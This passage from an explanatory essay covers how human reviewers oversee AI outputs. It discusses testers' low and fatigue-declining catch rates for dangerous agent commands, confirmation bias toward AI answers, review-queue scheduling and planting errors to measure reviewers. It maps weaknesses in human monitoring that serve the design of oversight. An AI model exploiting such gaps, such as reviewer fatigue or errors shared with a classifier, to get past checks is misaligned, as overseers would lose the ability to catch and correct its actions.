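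The testers caught 13.6% of these dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop supports the idea of fatigue, but the low early rate suggests that Turan's assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer is far too generous.

The results also show that a second check may add little if it tends to miss the same things as the first. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

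These figures come from a company testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command. People whose job is to look for errors would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Approval rates are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in its earlier account of auto mode, but perfectly attentive users would do the same if 3% of commands were bad. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude proposes is more informative, because it suggests that users may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist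 anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

### Confirmation bias

Giving reviewers more time doesn't necessarily help if they already expect the AI to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which people judged difficult questions with two possible answers, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

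In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a language model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

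| Study | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Model alone | 75% |
| First | Chat with the model | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then chat | 73% |
| Second | AI answer alone | 75% |
| Second | AI answer and research | 74% |
| Second | AI answer, research and guiding questions | 73% |
| Second | Research without AI (ten people) | 73% |

Someone who accepted every AI answer would have caught no errors but still scored 75%, as well as or better than any of these groups. In the second study, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument.

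Reading arguments for both sides did help participants in the first study to be more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Some participants also caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

These results are a good reason to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and to ask reviewers to look for evidence against an output as well as for it. But neither study tested hiding a verdict in a randomised comparison. The ten people who worked without AI were a separate group, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The participants were not experts, the models are now old, and a quarter of the answers were wrong, a much higher share than in most review queues.

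### Review queues

Even a perfect reviewer can't prevent harm if she reaches an output too late. Suppose the company's monitor flags 250 outputs a week, all worth reviewing, and reviewers handle 200, oldest first. The backlog grows by 50 a week. If an error can be corrected only within two weeks, then after ten weeks every review comes too late. The reviewers are as busy as before and the outputs as well chosen, but the reviews prevent no harm. If the company instead dropped the 50 least valuable flags each week, reviewers could check the other 200 in time.

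Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, analyse this problem for social media posts. Learning to defer is the study of when an automatic system should decide a case itself and when it should pass it to a person. Their system makes three decisions:

1. **Classification.** It keeps or removes each new post, based on its current estimate of how harmful that type of post is.
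2. **Admission.** It decides whether the post also joins the queue for human review.
3. **Scheduling.** When a reviewer is free, it decides which waiting post comes next.

A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or people stop looking at the post. The system learns a post's true harm only if someone reviews it, and the label arrives later when the queue is longer, so the posts the system admits to the queue determine how quickly it learns.

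If a post's type has an expected loss of r per period without review, and people look at it for ℓ periods, leaving it unreviewed costs rℓ. Lykouris and Weng's policy, BACID, admits the post if

βrℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting and β is a constant. With four types and a longest lifetime of 100 periods, their formula sets β to 0.05. A post that would lose 0.5 per period for 100 periods then joins the queue if at most two others of its type are waiting. One that would lose 0.1 per period joins only if none are. For scheduling, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by how quickly reviewers can handle that type, and picks the type with the highest result.

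Regret is measured per period against a benchmark that knows the average harms and has the same review capacity. If the system reviews nothing, or admits everything, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post, L. BACID's regret is at most of order √(KL) when conditions are steady, where K, the number of types, is small compared with L. If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, this bound would grow only about tenfold. No deterministic policy that follows a fixed rule can avoid regret of order √L in every case.

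Those results assume known average harms. When the system has to estimate them, adding a UCB bonus to the admission rule is not enough. In the paper's example, text posts are harmful half the time and stay in view 96 times as long as videos, which are harmful 95% of the time. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the system keeps every video. UCB normally avoids this kind of lock-in, but here its bonus covers only the benefit of reviewing the current post, and ignores the value of its label for decisions about later videos.

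Their solution is a separate queue that holds at most one post, from a type the system can't yet confidently keep or remove. Reviewers take that post first. The extra regret from learning then shrinks towards zero over time. An AI company could similarly reserve the next free review for a stream it knows too little about. The model assumes that every review reveals the truth, so it doesn't cover queues with tired or biased reviewers.

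### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in their queue. If reviewers catch about 90%, the company needs about 35 planted errors to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Planting ten a week would take three and a half weeks and use 5% of the review budget. The company would catch about 0.7 fewer real errors a week if those reviews would otherwise go to stream D.

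Finding out which reviewers miss errors, and when, takes more planted errors. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment, takes about 100 planted early in reviewers' sessions and another 100 planted late. At ten a week, this would take 20 weeks. The company also needs a separate catch rate for each stream to estimate the value of a review there.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Planting ten errors a week would raise the share of errors in a random sample of 200 from 2.8% to almost 8%, and people may look harder when they find errors more often. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Engineers have to make sure that a planted error does no damage if a reviewer misses it. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command.

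The catch rate matters most when reviewers report no errors. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, a week of 200 random reviews with no reported errors rules out only error rates above about 11%, compared with 1.5% if they catch every error.
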